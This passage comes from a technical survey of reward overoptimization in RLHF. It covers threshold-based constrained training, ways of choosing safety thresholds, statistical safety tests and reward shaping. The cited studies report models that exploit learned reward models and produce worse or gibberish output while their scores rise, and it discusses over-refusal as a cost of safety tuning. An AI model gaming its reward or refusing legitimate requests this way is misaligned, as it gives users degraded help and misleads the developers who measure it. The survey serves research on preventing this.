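| µ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model | At least the proxy point | Floor |
| All-PPO | Maximize a weighted sum of the proxies | At most the proxy point | Ceiling |
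| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model | Equal to the proxy point | Target |
| PPO-SAT | Minimize a weighted sum of squared distances from the proxy points | None beyond the objective | Target, with fixed weights |

Ordinary training keeps the model close to its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, only as a side condition, but the floor and target versions make this the main objective. Once every proxy has a threshold, none is left to maximize, and many policies may satisfy all the thresholds. Minimizing the divergence selects the one that changes the model least, and without the thresholds it would leave the model unchanged. Gao and colleagues had compared KL divergence to a resource that training uses up, and this objective uses no more of it than the thresholds require.

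For two proxies r₁ and r₂ with proxy points θ₁ and θ₂, the target version maximizes

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \xi_1\big(\mathbb{E}[r_1] - \theta_1\big) + \xi_2\big(\mathbb{E}[r_2] - \theta_2\big)$$

over the policy, while the multipliers ξ₁ and ξ₂ adjust. Each multiplier rises while its proxy is below the target and falls while it is above. With a floor, a multiplier can fall only to zero, at which point training stops rewarding the proxy but does nothing to lower it. With a target, the multiplier can become negative. Training then penalizes every response that raises the proxy, and the score comes back down.

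The researchers kept each multiplier between −1 and 1 in the target version and between 0 and 1 in the floor version. The weight on staying close to the starting model was 2 minus the sum of the two multipliers. For example, if intent is well below its target with a multiplier of 0.9, and METEOR is slightly above its target with a multiplier of −0.2, the weight on staying close is 1.3. If both proxies stay far below their targets for long enough, their multipliers approach 1 and the weight on staying close approaches 0.

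The right fixed weights would in theory produce the same policy, as with the constraint in Safe RLHF. A target is more practical because training finds the weights and the developer can state the goal as a pair of scores.

In the ceiling version, the objective rewards the same scores that the constraints hold down, so the multiplier has to cancel the reward exactly to hold a score at the ceiling. In one run the researchers plotted, the multipliers and scores swung widely throughout training. They note that such swings are worst when a threshold lies in the middle of a score's range, and that averaging over several runs can hide them. A proxy point usually lies inside the range, since by definition the score can go higher. Li and colleagues' later optimistic method is designed to prevent oscillation, but its multipliers never go below zero, so its guarantee as stated does not cover targets.

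PPO-SAT avoids multipliers but again requires choosing weights. As written, it also penalizes each response individually, whereas the other versions constrain averages. A single response's intent score is either 0 or 1, so with a target of 0.48, a response with the right intent loses (1 − 0.48)² = 0.27 and one with the wrong intent loses 0.48² = 0.23. The penalty therefore slightly favors the wrong intent, although the goal is for about half the responses to have the right one.

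### Results in the dialogue experiment

In the main comparison, the researchers trained every method for 128,000 steps with five random seeds. For fairness, they allowed ten exploratory runs to choose the fixed weights of ordinary PPO and of PPO-SAT, the same number they had used to find the proxy points. Ordinary PPO also had a KL penalty that adjusted itself to keep the divergence near 0.5, so the comparison was between thresholds on the proxies and a limit on how far the model moved.

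The floor and target versions achieved the highest evaluation scores, and the target version finished slightly ahead. The ceiling version kept both proxies below their limits but scored lower, which the researchers attribute to its instability.

In the floor version, intent kept rising past its proxy point, which may explain why this version finished slightly behind. Two features of the design could have caused the overshoot. Training that raises METEOR can also raise intent, and a floor doesn't limit how high intent can go. The function that kept the floor multipliers between 0 and 1 also never quite reaches 0, so training kept rewarding intent slightly even after it had passed the threshold.

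Changing the thresholds by 10 percent in either direction made the target version worse. With lower thresholds, performance improved faster at first, because the model reached them early and training could then focus on keeping it close to the starting model, but performance leveled off at a lower value. With higher thresholds, training did too little to limit divergence from the starting model and pushed the proxies past the point where they were useful. This is expected if the proxy points are close to the best thresholds. Since a 10 percent error was enough to hurt performance, a developer would need a fairly precise estimate.

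A further test ran training for three times the original length, with three seeds instead of five, and compared only ordinary PPO and the target version. The target version was more stable. Fixed weights that suit one length of training can be wrong for a longer one because the proxy scores keep rising, whereas a target stays the same.

These results support the method in a narrow sense. The same evaluation score was used to define the proxy points and to grade the final models, so the target version was aimed at the peak of the measure used to grade it. The fixed weights for PPO also came from this score, so the comparison is fair, but it does not show that human readers would prefer the result. The sample responses are poor for every method. When a doctor in one conversation says that an examination is needed, the target version replies "What is your condition? Do you have any fever?",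 as if it were the doctor. Ordinary PPO replies "What's the matter? You're always so busy."

### Finding the thresholds within one run

Ten exploratory runs are expensive for a large model. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore also let the thresholds change during a single run, using the Nelder-Mead method, which searches for the maximum of a function without needing its slope. With two proxies, the search works with three pairs of thresholds, which form a triangle on a graph of intent against METEOR. It proceeds as follows:

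1. Train the model toward each of the three pairs in turn, using the target version, and measure the evaluation score at each.
2. Drop the worst pair and try its mirror image on the other side of the remaining two. If the worst pair is (0.42, 0.18) and the others are (0.46, 0.20) and (0.44, 0.22), their midpoint is (0.45, 0.21) and the new pair is (0.48, 0.24).
3. If the new pair is the best so far, try going twice as far in the same direction. If it is still poor, try a pair halfway between the midpoint and the one that was dropped.
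4. If that fails too, shrink the whole triangle toward the best pair. Then repeat from step 2.

The search took one run of 256,000 steps, twice the usual length. Ten exploratory runs plus one final run take about 1.4 million steps, more than five times as many. The search still achieved strong evaluation scores. In one example, the thresholds converged to the highest point of the surface fitted earlier, but in another they stopped at a lower, local peak.

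The researchers started the search from thresholds close to the untrained model's scores, because otherwise it produced combinations that no policy could reach, such as a very high METEOR score with very low intent. They also dropped any pair that the model had not reached within an eighth of the run. The range of achievable pairs was small, and they acknowledge that the first triangle may already have contained a fairly good one.

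Searching within one run also assumes that the evaluation score depends only on the thresholds and not on the path the model took to reach them. The algorithm relied on this assumption when it returned to a pair of thresholds within 5 percent of an earlier pair and reused the old measurement. The assumption is doubtful if the search has pushed the model past the peak and then back, because bringing a score back to its threshold may not undo the damage from exceeding it. In experiments on repeated rounds of training, Wolf and colleagues found that policies carried over from an overoptimized round often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

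### The need for ground truth

Developers use a proxy because true performance is expensive to measure, but finding the proxy point requires measuring it. Moskovitz and colleagues say this is a weakness of all their methods, and suggest that well-funded developers could pause training periodically to have human evaluators assess the model. In their own experiment, the ground truth was a formula, so each measurement took almost no resources.

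Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, clarify what such measurements have to establish. They studied methods that choose among sampled responses without changing the model. One of these, soft best-of-n, draws n responses and picks one at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to win. A parameter λ controls how strongly the score counts. As λ increases, the true reward changes according to

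$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{true reward}] = \mathrm{Cov}(\text{true reward},\ \text{proxy score})$$

where the covariance is taken over the responses that the method currently selects. While it is positive, a higher proxy score still tends to mean a better response, and more optimization helps. At the peak it is zero. Beyond the peak it is negative, and the responses with the higher scores are on average the worse ones. The same equation holds for the best policy under a KL penalty, where λ is the weight on the proxy. A developer could therefore test whether training has passed the peak by having people rate a sample of the current model's responses and checking whether the ratings still rise with the proxy score.

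A proxy's correlation with human judgment on ordinary responses doesn't show where overoptimization begins, because that depends on the covariance among the optimized model's responses. In an artificial test, Khalaf and colleagues made a proxy that matched the true reward except in the top few percent of its range, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5 percent of responses, choosing λ well raised the true reward by about 10 percent over ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 samples.

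The HedgeTune algorithm solves for the best setting from a set of responses that have both a proxy score and a true score. It needs the true scores only once, for calibration, and the HedgeTune paper suggests that a strong AI judge or a costly reward model could provide them. In that case, the true scores would themselves be a flawed proxy, and the quality of the threshold would depend on the judge or reward model that produced them.

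True performance may also have no peak, or more than one. It can rise throughout, or it can fall from the start, and if it falls from the start, the best choice is not to optimize. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that the true reward has at most one peak or trough as optimization increases. They state it for any bounded true reward, but it needs a further condition, for instance that true quality rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases. As a counterexample without such a condition, suppose that a response scoring above a share u of all responses has true quality u − 1.31u⁴ + 0.83u²⁰. Best-of-n then gives an average quality of 0.31 with two samples, 0.25 with ten and 0.42 with a hundred. A developer who stopped at the first decline would settle for two samples. Nelder-Mead can fail in the same way, as it did when it stopped at a local peak.

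Signals from the training process are a poor substitute for measurements of true performance. Wahi points out that true performance may start to fall while the proxy is still improving, so waiting for the proxy to level off can be too late. *EvalStop* (2026) compared several rules for stopping training runs when overoptimization begins. Stopping at a fixed fraction of the planned training halted 64.5 percent of healthy runs. Stopping when the training loss leveled off caught 38.3 percent of the runs that were exploiting the reward model and halted 24.7 percent of healthy ones. A rule that used a separate evaluation signal halted 1.5 percent of healthy runs, and 98.3 percent of its alarms were correct.

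An automatic detector of overoptimization could reduce how often developers need to measure true performance. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used one to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B. GPT-4 judged the resulting model better than models trained to the end with the same reward model, with or without a KL penalty. Developers still have to check such a detector against true performance before relying on it for a new model or kind of response.

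### Why the point moves

Several results suggest that the proxy score at which overoptimization begins changes from one project to the next, so an expensive search for it may have to be repeated. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the position of the peak in the true score depended on the proxy's size, the amount of data used to train it, and whether the optimization method was best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

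In the simplified model by Aouad and colleagues, the limit on KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The exact limit also depends on the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, which is hard to measure, and on constant factors that the proof does not specify. The rule therefore describes how the limit should change with more data, but does not give its value.

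Scores learned from comparisons have no fixed zero point, so a threshold may not carry over when the reward model is retrained. Wolf and colleagues retrained theirs in every round, and a first-round threshold would have had no clear meaning in the fourth. The cost model in Safe RLHF has less of this problem because its zero marks the border between safe and unsafe responses, but that border is not necessarily where further optimization stops helping.

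The policy can also change while its average proxy score stays at the threshold, and some of the policies that meet the threshold may exploit the proxy more than others. The surface that Moskovitz and colleagues fitted cannot represent these differences because it assigns a single evaluation score to each pair of proxy scores. They also fitted it to data from runs without a KL penalty, then applied the thresholds in training whose main objective was to keep the KL divergence low. Their thresholds worked well despite this mismatch, but the evidence comes from a single task with simple proxies.

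### Testing the method with a learned reward model

A learned reward model has different weaknesses from a fixed formula like METEOR. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the target version on a learned reward model, as a baseline for their own method. They trained Alpaca-7B on proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter gold model stood in for human judges. To find the proxy point, they ran unconstrained training several times, noted where the gold score began to fall, and used the most conservative value.

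Training held the proxy score near the threshold, but the gold score kept changing. The researchers concluded that the proxy score alone may not be enough to identify where overoptimization begins. The method was also unstable, and response length varied unpredictably during training.

Another of their measurements helps explain why. They sorted responses by whether every token was plausible given the reward model's training data. In one experiment, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9 percent of comparisons for responses with only plausible tokens, but on just 58.1 percent, not far above chance, for the rest. The share of responses with implausible tokens grew as training went on. Two policies can therefore have the same average score even though the score is much less reliable for one of them. The new method discourages implausible tokens directly, with no threshold on the score,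 and it reached the highest gold score with all three proxies.

This test was hard on the target version and not entirely fair. The researchers were evaluating a rival to their own method, and they changed how the rival limits its multipliers because their training had fewer steps. They also used a single reward model, whereas the target version is mainly meant to balance several. With one proxy, it reduces to ordinary training with a KL penalty whose strength is set by the target, so in theory it could not do better than a KL penalty of the right strength. The drifting gold score is still a problem for the method, since a stable threshold was supposed to keep the proxy in the range where it is useful.

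### Applying the idea to harmlessness

There appears to be no well-known example of using a proxy point as the threshold on a harmlessness score, although it is an obvious next step. Work on harmlessness usually sets the threshold in other ways. In Safe RLHF, as Pandit and colleagues describe it, the developer fixes a numerical limit on harmfulness in advance. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) come closer in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They study a system that discards sampled responses below a given safety score and returns the most helpful of the rest. The threshold stays fixed, but under some conditions the system becomes more likely to return an unsafe response as it draws more samples. The proxy point for safety would then depend on how hard the system optimizes for helpfulness.

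For harmlessness, the threshold also depends on how evaluators measure true performance. If they count only harmful answers, raising the safety score through more refusals would never lower true performance, and there might be no peak to find. Over-refusal produces a peak only if evaluators also give credit for useful answers, and the peak's position depends on how much credit they give. Setting the threshold is therefore partly a decision about how to trade safety against helpfulness.

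When harmful answers are rare, finding a peak in true safety takes a very large number of labels. Suppose a developer wants to detect a rise in a model's rate of harmful responses from 0.1 to 0.2 percent between two stages of training. For an 80 percent chance of doing so at the usual 5 percent significance level, people would have to label about 23,500 responses from each stage. Comparing eight thresholds with this precision would take nearly 190,000 labels, and the developer might have to repeat the search after changing the reward model.

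## Other ways to choose the threshold

Finding the point where overoptimization begins can take more labels than a project can collect, so researchers have mostly used thresholds that are easier to obtain. They have used the score that separates responses annotators label safe from those they label unsafe, the score above which a judge accepts most responses, and the starting model's score plus a required improvement. With any of these thresholds, a developer can then use a statistical test to add a margin for sampling error.

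### The border between safe and unsafe labels

Safe RLHF (Dai et al.) took its first threshold, a mean cost of at most zero, from the border between safe and unsafe labels. That border can be checked against human judgments. On the paper's evaluation prompts, about half of Alpaca-7B's responses scored above zero, close to the 53 percent that human annotators judged harmful.

The meaning of zero depends on the labeling rules. The 14 categories of harm include terrorism and child abuse, but also lying, adult content and "controversial topics, politics". The label has no degrees, so an insult and instructions for a bomb both count as unsafe. The research team also trained the annotators to share its view. The 70 annotators it kept, from about 200 candidates, had all matched the team's answers at least 90 percent of the time. The team accepted a batch of labels only if a sample showed the same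 level of agreement. A developer who reuses the cost model with a threshold of zero therefore adopts the team's guidelines.

Dai and colleagues later lowered their threshold to −3 with an offset, which they describe as a way to control the probability of harmful responses. The cost model's loss suggests how to interpret the offset, because its label-based term treats 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜ) as the probability that annotators will call a response with cost C unsafe. That probability is 50 percent at a cost of 0 and 4.7 percent at −3. A developer willing to accept a probability p could set the threshold at ln(p/(1 − p)), which is −4.6 for 1 percent.

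This conversion is only rough, partly because the cost model is also trained on comparisons, which can stretch its scores until they no longer match the frequency of unsafe labels. Another reason is that the threshold applies to the mean score. If half the responses score −9 and half score 3, the mean is −3, but the formula predicts that annotators would call 48 percent of the responses unsafe.

Some projects use a threshold of zero without the labels that give zero its meaning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* trained a cost model on comparisons alone, which leaves its zero arbitrary, but counted responses with a cost above zero as harmful. Du and colleagues also write their constraint with a threshold of 0, "for simplicity". This simplification is valid in theory, because subtracting the threshold from the cost turns any threshold into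 0, but someone still has to decide how much to subtract.

### A score that a judge mostly accepts

A developer with a safety score but no safe/unsafe labels can choose a threshold by having a judge rate responses across the range of scores. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) does this for SITAlign, a method named after satisficing, economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for a good-enough option. The researchers took prompts from a public safety dataset and had Zephyr-7B-β, a small chat model, write 20 responses to each. A reward model scored the responses for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. The researchers divided the scale into six equal bins, put the same number of responses in each, and asked GPT-4 whether each response was harmless. The share judged harmless rose with the score and exceeded 90 percent for scores of −12 or higher. They concluded that −12 was a sufficient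 threshold and that choosing one is "not particularly challenging in practice".

SITAlign applies the threshold while the model is writing, without retraining it. For each new token, it takes ten candidates from an existing model. It lets a model complete the response after each candidate to estimate how helpful and how harmless the finished response would be. From these estimates it calculates a Lagrange multiplier, then makes the candidates with the best combined score more probable. Computing the exact multiplier for every token would take too long, so SITAlign uses an approximation around zero. The approximation is likely to be worst for strict thresholds, which need a large multiplier.

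For the main test, GPT-4 compared SITAlign's responses with those of the unmodified model. A threshold of −12 met the goal of having SITAlign win or tie on harmlessness in at least 50 percent of comparisons. At that threshold, SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness exceeded MOD's by a margin of 22.3 percent. MOD is an earlier method that maximizes a weighted sum of scores. When a user asked which tools would help to dismember a body, both methods refused. MOD asked the user not to promote violence, while SITAlign suggested a funeral director or medical examiner for questions about the legal handling of remains.

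However, MOD had a higher win-tie rate for harmlessness, so the two methods made different trade-offs. With a lower weight on harmlessness, MOD would probably have been more helpful too. The result shows that accepting less harmlessness allowed more helpfulness. We would need to compare the methods at equal harmlessness to show that a threshold works better than a well-chosen weight.

Some of the remaining 10 percent may be harmless responses that GPT-4 wrongly rejected, in which case the threshold works better than it appears to. Others may be harmful responses that the reward model scored too highly. A higher threshold might not remove these, because the score doesn't reflect what makes them harmful. Telling the two kinds apart would require human judgments.

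The estimate of 90 percent may also be imprecise. The paper's description implies 20 responses per bin, so 40 responses scored −12 or higher. If GPT-4 accepted 36 of those 40, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77 to 96 percent.

The share of harmless responses can also be lower just above a threshold than the average for all responses above it. Suppose 86 percent of responses scoring between −12 and −6 are harmless, and 96 percent of those scoring above −6. If the two bins are the same size, the average above −12 is 91 percent. But a system that trades harmlessness for helpfulness will produce many responses that score close to −12, where the rate is 86 percent or lower. SITAlign's constraint also applies to the expected score of the finished response, so individual responses can score below −12.

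Optimizing for helpfulness can change the rate of harmful responses above the threshold even if the scores stay the same. The responses GPT-4 judged in the six bins were ordinary ones from Zephyr-7B-β that had not been selected for helpfulness. Suppose 10 percent of the responses above the threshold are harmful, and that these are especially detailed and obliging. If selection for helpfulness makes each of them three times as likely to be chosen as a harmless one, their share rises to 25 percent. A developer can detect this by repeating the binning on responses from the optimized system, and can then raise the threshold if necessary. The SITAlign test used optimized responses, but it measured whether they were at least as harmless as the unmodified model's, not how many were harmful. The paper lists the effect of satisficing on overoptimization as an open question.

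### A required improvement over the starting model

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, require the trained model to be safer than the starting model by a fixed amount b:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[S] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[S] \ge b$$

For any given safety score S, requiring an improvement of b over the starting model is the same as setting an absolute threshold at the starting model's mean plus b, but the two can differ when the score model is retrained. Comparisons between two responses to the same prompt don't fix the overall level of scores for that prompt, so retraining can shift the scores by a different amount for each prompt. Suppose a retrained score model adds 4 points to every response to one prompt and subtracts 1 point from every response to another, and both prompts are equally common. The comparisons come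 out the same, but every policy's mean rises by 1.5, so a fixed threshold becomes easier to meet. A required improvement is unaffected because the starting model's mean also rises by 1.5. A change of scale does affect it. If the retrained scores are twice as spread out, a required improvement of 3 points is half as demanding.

Huang and colleagues call their approach one-shot because it trains the policy only once:

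1. The starting model writes 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a reward model and a safety model score them.
2. The mean safety score of these responses, plus b, gives the threshold.
3. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty predicts how safe the model would be at each multiplier λ. A search finds the λ that meets the threshold.
4. Ordinary preference training then optimizes R + λS, with λ fixed.

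They tested this on Alpaca-7B with the scoring models from the first round of Safe RLHF, reversing the sign of the cost. Aligning each model took about 15 hours on one graphics processor. They trained eight models with different requirements and measured how much the average safety score improved on test prompts:

| Multiplier | Predicted improvement | Measured improvement (95% confidence interval) |
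|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

The prediction was within the interval for six of the eight models, and the other two improved more than predicted. For the three strictest requirements, most of the interval was below the prediction, so those models probably fell slightly short. A requirement can also be negative, as in the first row, which allows the trained model to be less safe than the starting one.

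About 600 prompts were enough to calculate a stable multiplier, but the multiplier came out too high when each prompt had fewer than about 100 responses, especially for strict requirements. A model trained with too high a multiplier would be safer and less helpful than the developer intended.

A second version of the method replaces the scoring models with two models trained using DPO, one on helpfulness comparisons and one on safety comparisons, and infers the scores from their probabilities. Each inferred score includes an unknown constant that depends on the prompt, so an absolute threshold can't be applied. A required improvement can be, because it is a difference between two scores for the same prompt and the constant cancels. The second version performed slightly worse, partly because these probabilities predicted human preferences less reliably than the scoring models did.

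The main weakness of requiring an improvement is that the result depends on how safe the starting model was. A model could improve considerably on Alpaca-7B, for example, and still be harmful. If the starting model already refuses too often, any further improvement may mean more refusals. Repeating the requirement makes this worse. If each of five successive versions has to beat the previous one by 2 points, the score rises by 10 points, perhaps well past the point where it means anything. The approach is better suited to updating a model that people already use and consider safe enough, where b = 0 requires only that the average score does not get worse.

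In later work, Chittepu and colleagues find the multiplier in a similar way but return to an absolute limit on cost. They warn that the calculation may be sensitive to differences between the prompts used for it and those in deployment. The same applies to a required improvement. Suppose training raises the safety score by 10 points on risky prompts and leaves it unchanged on the rest. The average improvement is 3 points if 30 percent of prompts are risky, but half a point if 5 percent are.

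### A statistical test of the trained model

A model can meet a threshold on the sampled responses by luck and miss it on average. HC-RLHF, the method that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* introduced in 2025, limits the probability of this error. It follows the Seldonian framework, a general design for learning algorithms that must satisfy

$$P(\text{the algorithm returns an unsafe model}) \le \delta$$

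where the user chooses δ and the definition of "unsafe". For HC-RLHF, a model is unsafe if its true mean cost is above the threshold τ.

The algorithm sets aside some of the prompts before training. It trains a candidate model on the rest, then has the candidate respond to the held-out prompts and scores these responses with the cost model. The candidate passes if

$$\bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \le \tau$$

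where C̄ is the mean cost of the m held-out responses and s is their standard deviation. The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for a large sample and δ = 0.1. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The held-out prompts are necessary because training repeatedly adjusts the model to do well on its own data, so costs measured there tend to look too good.

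Suppose the threshold is 0, δ is 0.1, and the costs of 4,000 held-out responses have a standard deviation of 5. The test adds 0.10 to the mean cost. A model with a mean of −0.2 passes, while one with a mean of −0.05 fails even though its mean is below the threshold. With only 100 responses, the test adds 0.65, so the mean has to be −0.65 or lower to pass.

To make a pass more likely, HC-RLHF also trains the candidate under a stricter constraint. It requires the mean cost plus K standard deviations to be at most τ, where

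$$K = 4\,\frac{t_B}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_m}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here B is the number of examples in each training batch, and t_B and t_m are the t-factors for the two sample sizes. The researchers chose the coefficients 4 and 2 because they balanced safety and helpfulness well. The extra strictness can be much larger than the test requires. With a batch of 64 and the numbers above, K is about 0.69, so the training target is a mean cost of −3.4 instead of 0. Nearly all of the extra strictness comes from the small batch.

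This complicates comparisons with Safe RLHF at the same nominal threshold, because HC-RLHF in effect aims for a lower one. In one experiment, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with each method at thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. They ran each combination only once. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 preferred the HC-RLHF model for harmlessness 46 times and the Safe RLHF model 29 times, with 25 ties. It also preferred the HC-RLHF model for helpfulness, by 55 to 30.

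To check the guarantee, the researchers ran the whole procedure 30 times on a smaller model, with a threshold of 0 and δ = 0.1. None of the returned models was unsafe. If the runs are independent, that is just enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 10 percent. But every candidate passed the test, so the experiment supports the stricter training constraint more than it supports the test.

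For the guarantee to hold, the held-out responses must be independent and their mean must be approximately normally distributed. Normality is a reasonable assumption for a large sample unless a few extreme costs dominate it. If the costs have known limits, a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality instead of assuming normality, but the test becomes stricter. In the example with 4,000 responses, Hoeffding's inequality would add 0.68 to the mean if costs were between −20 and 20, compared with 0.10 for the t-test. The prompts in deployment must also resemble those in the test, but the paper acknowledges that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection and that harmful prompts may become more common.

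The probability δ limits how often the whole procedure returns an unsafe model, but it is easily mistaken for a limit on how likely a model that has passed is to be unsafe. Suppose a developer runs the procedure 100 times with δ = 0.1, and every candidate is slightly above the threshold. Up to about ten of them will pass, and all of those will be unsafe. The framework also counts "No Solution Found" as safe, although the developer may respond by deploying the base model, which could be worse than the rejected candidate.

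Above all, the guarantee applies only to the cost model's score. If the cost model gives low costs to a whole class of harmful responses, a model that produces many of them can still pass without contradicting the theorem. The test makes it more certain that a model meets a given threshold, but the developer still has to find a threshold that corresponds to acceptable behavior.

The same kind of test would be more informative if it used human labels instead of the cost model's scores. If people examined 2,302 randomly chosen held-out responses and found none harmful, the developer could be 90 percent confident that the rate of harmful responses was below 0.1 percent. The result would then depend on the annotators' judgment and the choice of prompts.

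### Deciding how much harm to accept

Before choosing a threshold, a developer can trace how helpfulness changes with it. For a first estimate, the developer reweights samples from the starting model for each multiplier and calculates their mean helpfulness and safety. Each multiplier gives one point on the curve. Training a few models at different points then shows whether the estimate holds. Human raters or models not used in training are best for measuring both quantities, because the training scores may overstate how well the model behaves.

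Huang and colleagues traced such a curve with their eight models. Larger multipliers generally made responses safer but less helpful, as measured by both the scoring models and GPT-4's comparisons. When the SITAlign researchers varied their threshold, stricter values reduced helpfulness, while the win-tie rate for harmlessness rose slightly and then leveled off. They took this as evidence that a threshold is enough. However, a win-tie rate can level off while the number of rare but serious failures is still falling, so a stricter threshold might still improve safety.

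Some curves have a bend that looks like a natural place to stop, but whether to stop there depends on how much helpfulness the developer is willing to give up for safety. In the earlier example with three responses, lowering the mean cost by one unit reduces helpfulness by 1/4 of a point until the threshold reaches −1, and by 2/3 of a point after that. The bend is therefore the best choice only if avoiding a unit of cost is worth between 1/4 and 2/3 of a point of helpfulness to the developer. If it is worth more, the best policy is to refuse every time, and if it is worth less, the unsafe answer is best. On a smooth curve, where the bend appears to be also depends on the scale of the axes.

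The choice of threshold depends on facts that the scores do not contain. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million prompts a day, 1 percent of them are risky, and it answers one risky prompt in a thousand harmfully. It then gives 100 harmful answers a day. That may be tolerable if the typical harm is a rude remark, but not if it is working instructions for a weapon. Whether it is tolerable also depends on who bears the harm, whether the same information is easy to find elsewhere, and what people lose when the model refuses.

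Published research reports rates of unsafe responses but offers no common standard for an acceptable rate. Human annotators judged 2.45 percent of responses from the final Safe RLHF model harmful. GPT-4 rejected up to 10 percent of the responses above SITAlign's threshold, and the cost model in the HC-RLHF experiments scored 1 to 3 percent of that method's responses on the harmful side of zero. These rates come from different prompts and judges, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean a safer model. The HC-RLHF paper leaves both τ and δ to the user, and *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* notes that acceptable thresholds vary widely between users, contexts and tasks.

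With a single threshold on a single score, a developer also has to make one decision for very different harms. Separate scores with separate thresholds would let the developer tolerate some rudeness but almost no help with weapons. The formulation by Huang and colleagues allows any number of such requirements, but their experiments used only one because they lacked suitable datasets.

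## Rewards that stop growing once the score is high enough

A Lagrange multiplier enforces a threshold by adjusting the weight of the score during training. Developers can instead build the threshold into the reward, so that a higher score adds little or no reward above it. The threshold then applies to each response separately, and a very safe response gets no extra reward to offset an unsafe one.

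Four shapes are common. In the table, r is the score of a response, and S and R are its safety and helpfulness scores.

| Shape | Reward | Below the level | Above the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | min(r, B) | Each point of score earns a point | More score earns nothing |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^−(r − c)) | Gains grow toward the center c | Gains shrink gradually toward zero |
| Pass/fail | B if r ≥ m, otherwise 0 | More score earns nothing until it reaches m | More score earns nothing |
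| Switch | S if S < τ, otherwise R | Only safety counts | Only helpfulness counts |

With a sigmoid centered on 0, raising the score from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03.

A reward that goes flat above a cap works like a floor on the score, because it doesn't push higher scores back down. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward/β). All responses that score above the cap get the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the starting model. Without the cap, and with β at 0.5, a response's probability relative to one that scores two points lower would rise by a factor of about 55. The cap removes the pressure toward ever higher scores, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular share of responses will reach the cap.

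### Ceilings and sigmoids in training

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several of these shapes on Gemma2-2B, a small Google language model. They trained it with PPO on a learned score for general preference, not safety. When they used the unshaped score as the reward, the score kept rising while a separate AI judge increasingly preferred the starting model's responses. Some of the output became gibberish, such as "celestial gardens for efficient holographic compass landmarks" in response to a request for a presentation on chip design in aerospace.

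Replacing the score r with min(r, 5) greatly reduced the decline. Raising the KL penalty's strength from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect, with a lower final score but better responses according to the judge. Fu and colleagues concluded from their experiments that the reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually, because early gains in the score are safer to pursue than later ones.

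Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), follows both principles:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid, and the M reference scores are for responses the starting model gave to the same prompt. Each term is the predicted probability that people will prefer the new response to the reference response. Using one reference response worked about as well as using ten.

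The predicted preference matched the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8 but became unreliable above that level, where PAR weakens the incentive without removing it. The sigmoid's slope is 64 percent of its maximum at 0.8 and 19 percent at 0.95.

The table shows how often the judge preferred each trained model to the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test instructions, after correcting for response length. In the formulas, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, and r₈₅ is the 85th percentile of the reference scores.

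| Reward | Formula | Win rate | Fixed limits on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | r | 0.1% | None |
| Standardized | (r − μ)/s | 0.03% | None |
| Clipped | r, kept between μ − s and μ + s | 0.0% | None |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − r₈₅) | 47.6% | Upper only |
| Min-max | (r − min)/(max − min) | 67.0% | Both |
| PAR | σ(r − r_ref), averaged | 70.8% | Both |

Averaging the weights of five reward models, without changing the shape of the reward, reached a win rate of 60.7 percent. When the researchers doubled the length of training, the win rates of min-max scaling and the averaged reward model declined, while PAR's stayed high. PAR did little to raise the peak win rate. Its main benefit was keeping the win rate high for longer, which makes it less critical to stop training at the right time.

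### Why clipping failed

Clipping limits every reward to a range, yet the clipped model lost almost every comparison and wrote responses more than three times as long as the starting model's. Fu and colleagues do not explain this, but one possible reason is that the range moves with the policy's scores. Suppose the scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, so the highest possible reward is 2. If training raises the mean to 6 and the standard deviation stays the same, the highest possible reward becomes 8. The policy can therefore keep earning more reward by raising its scores.

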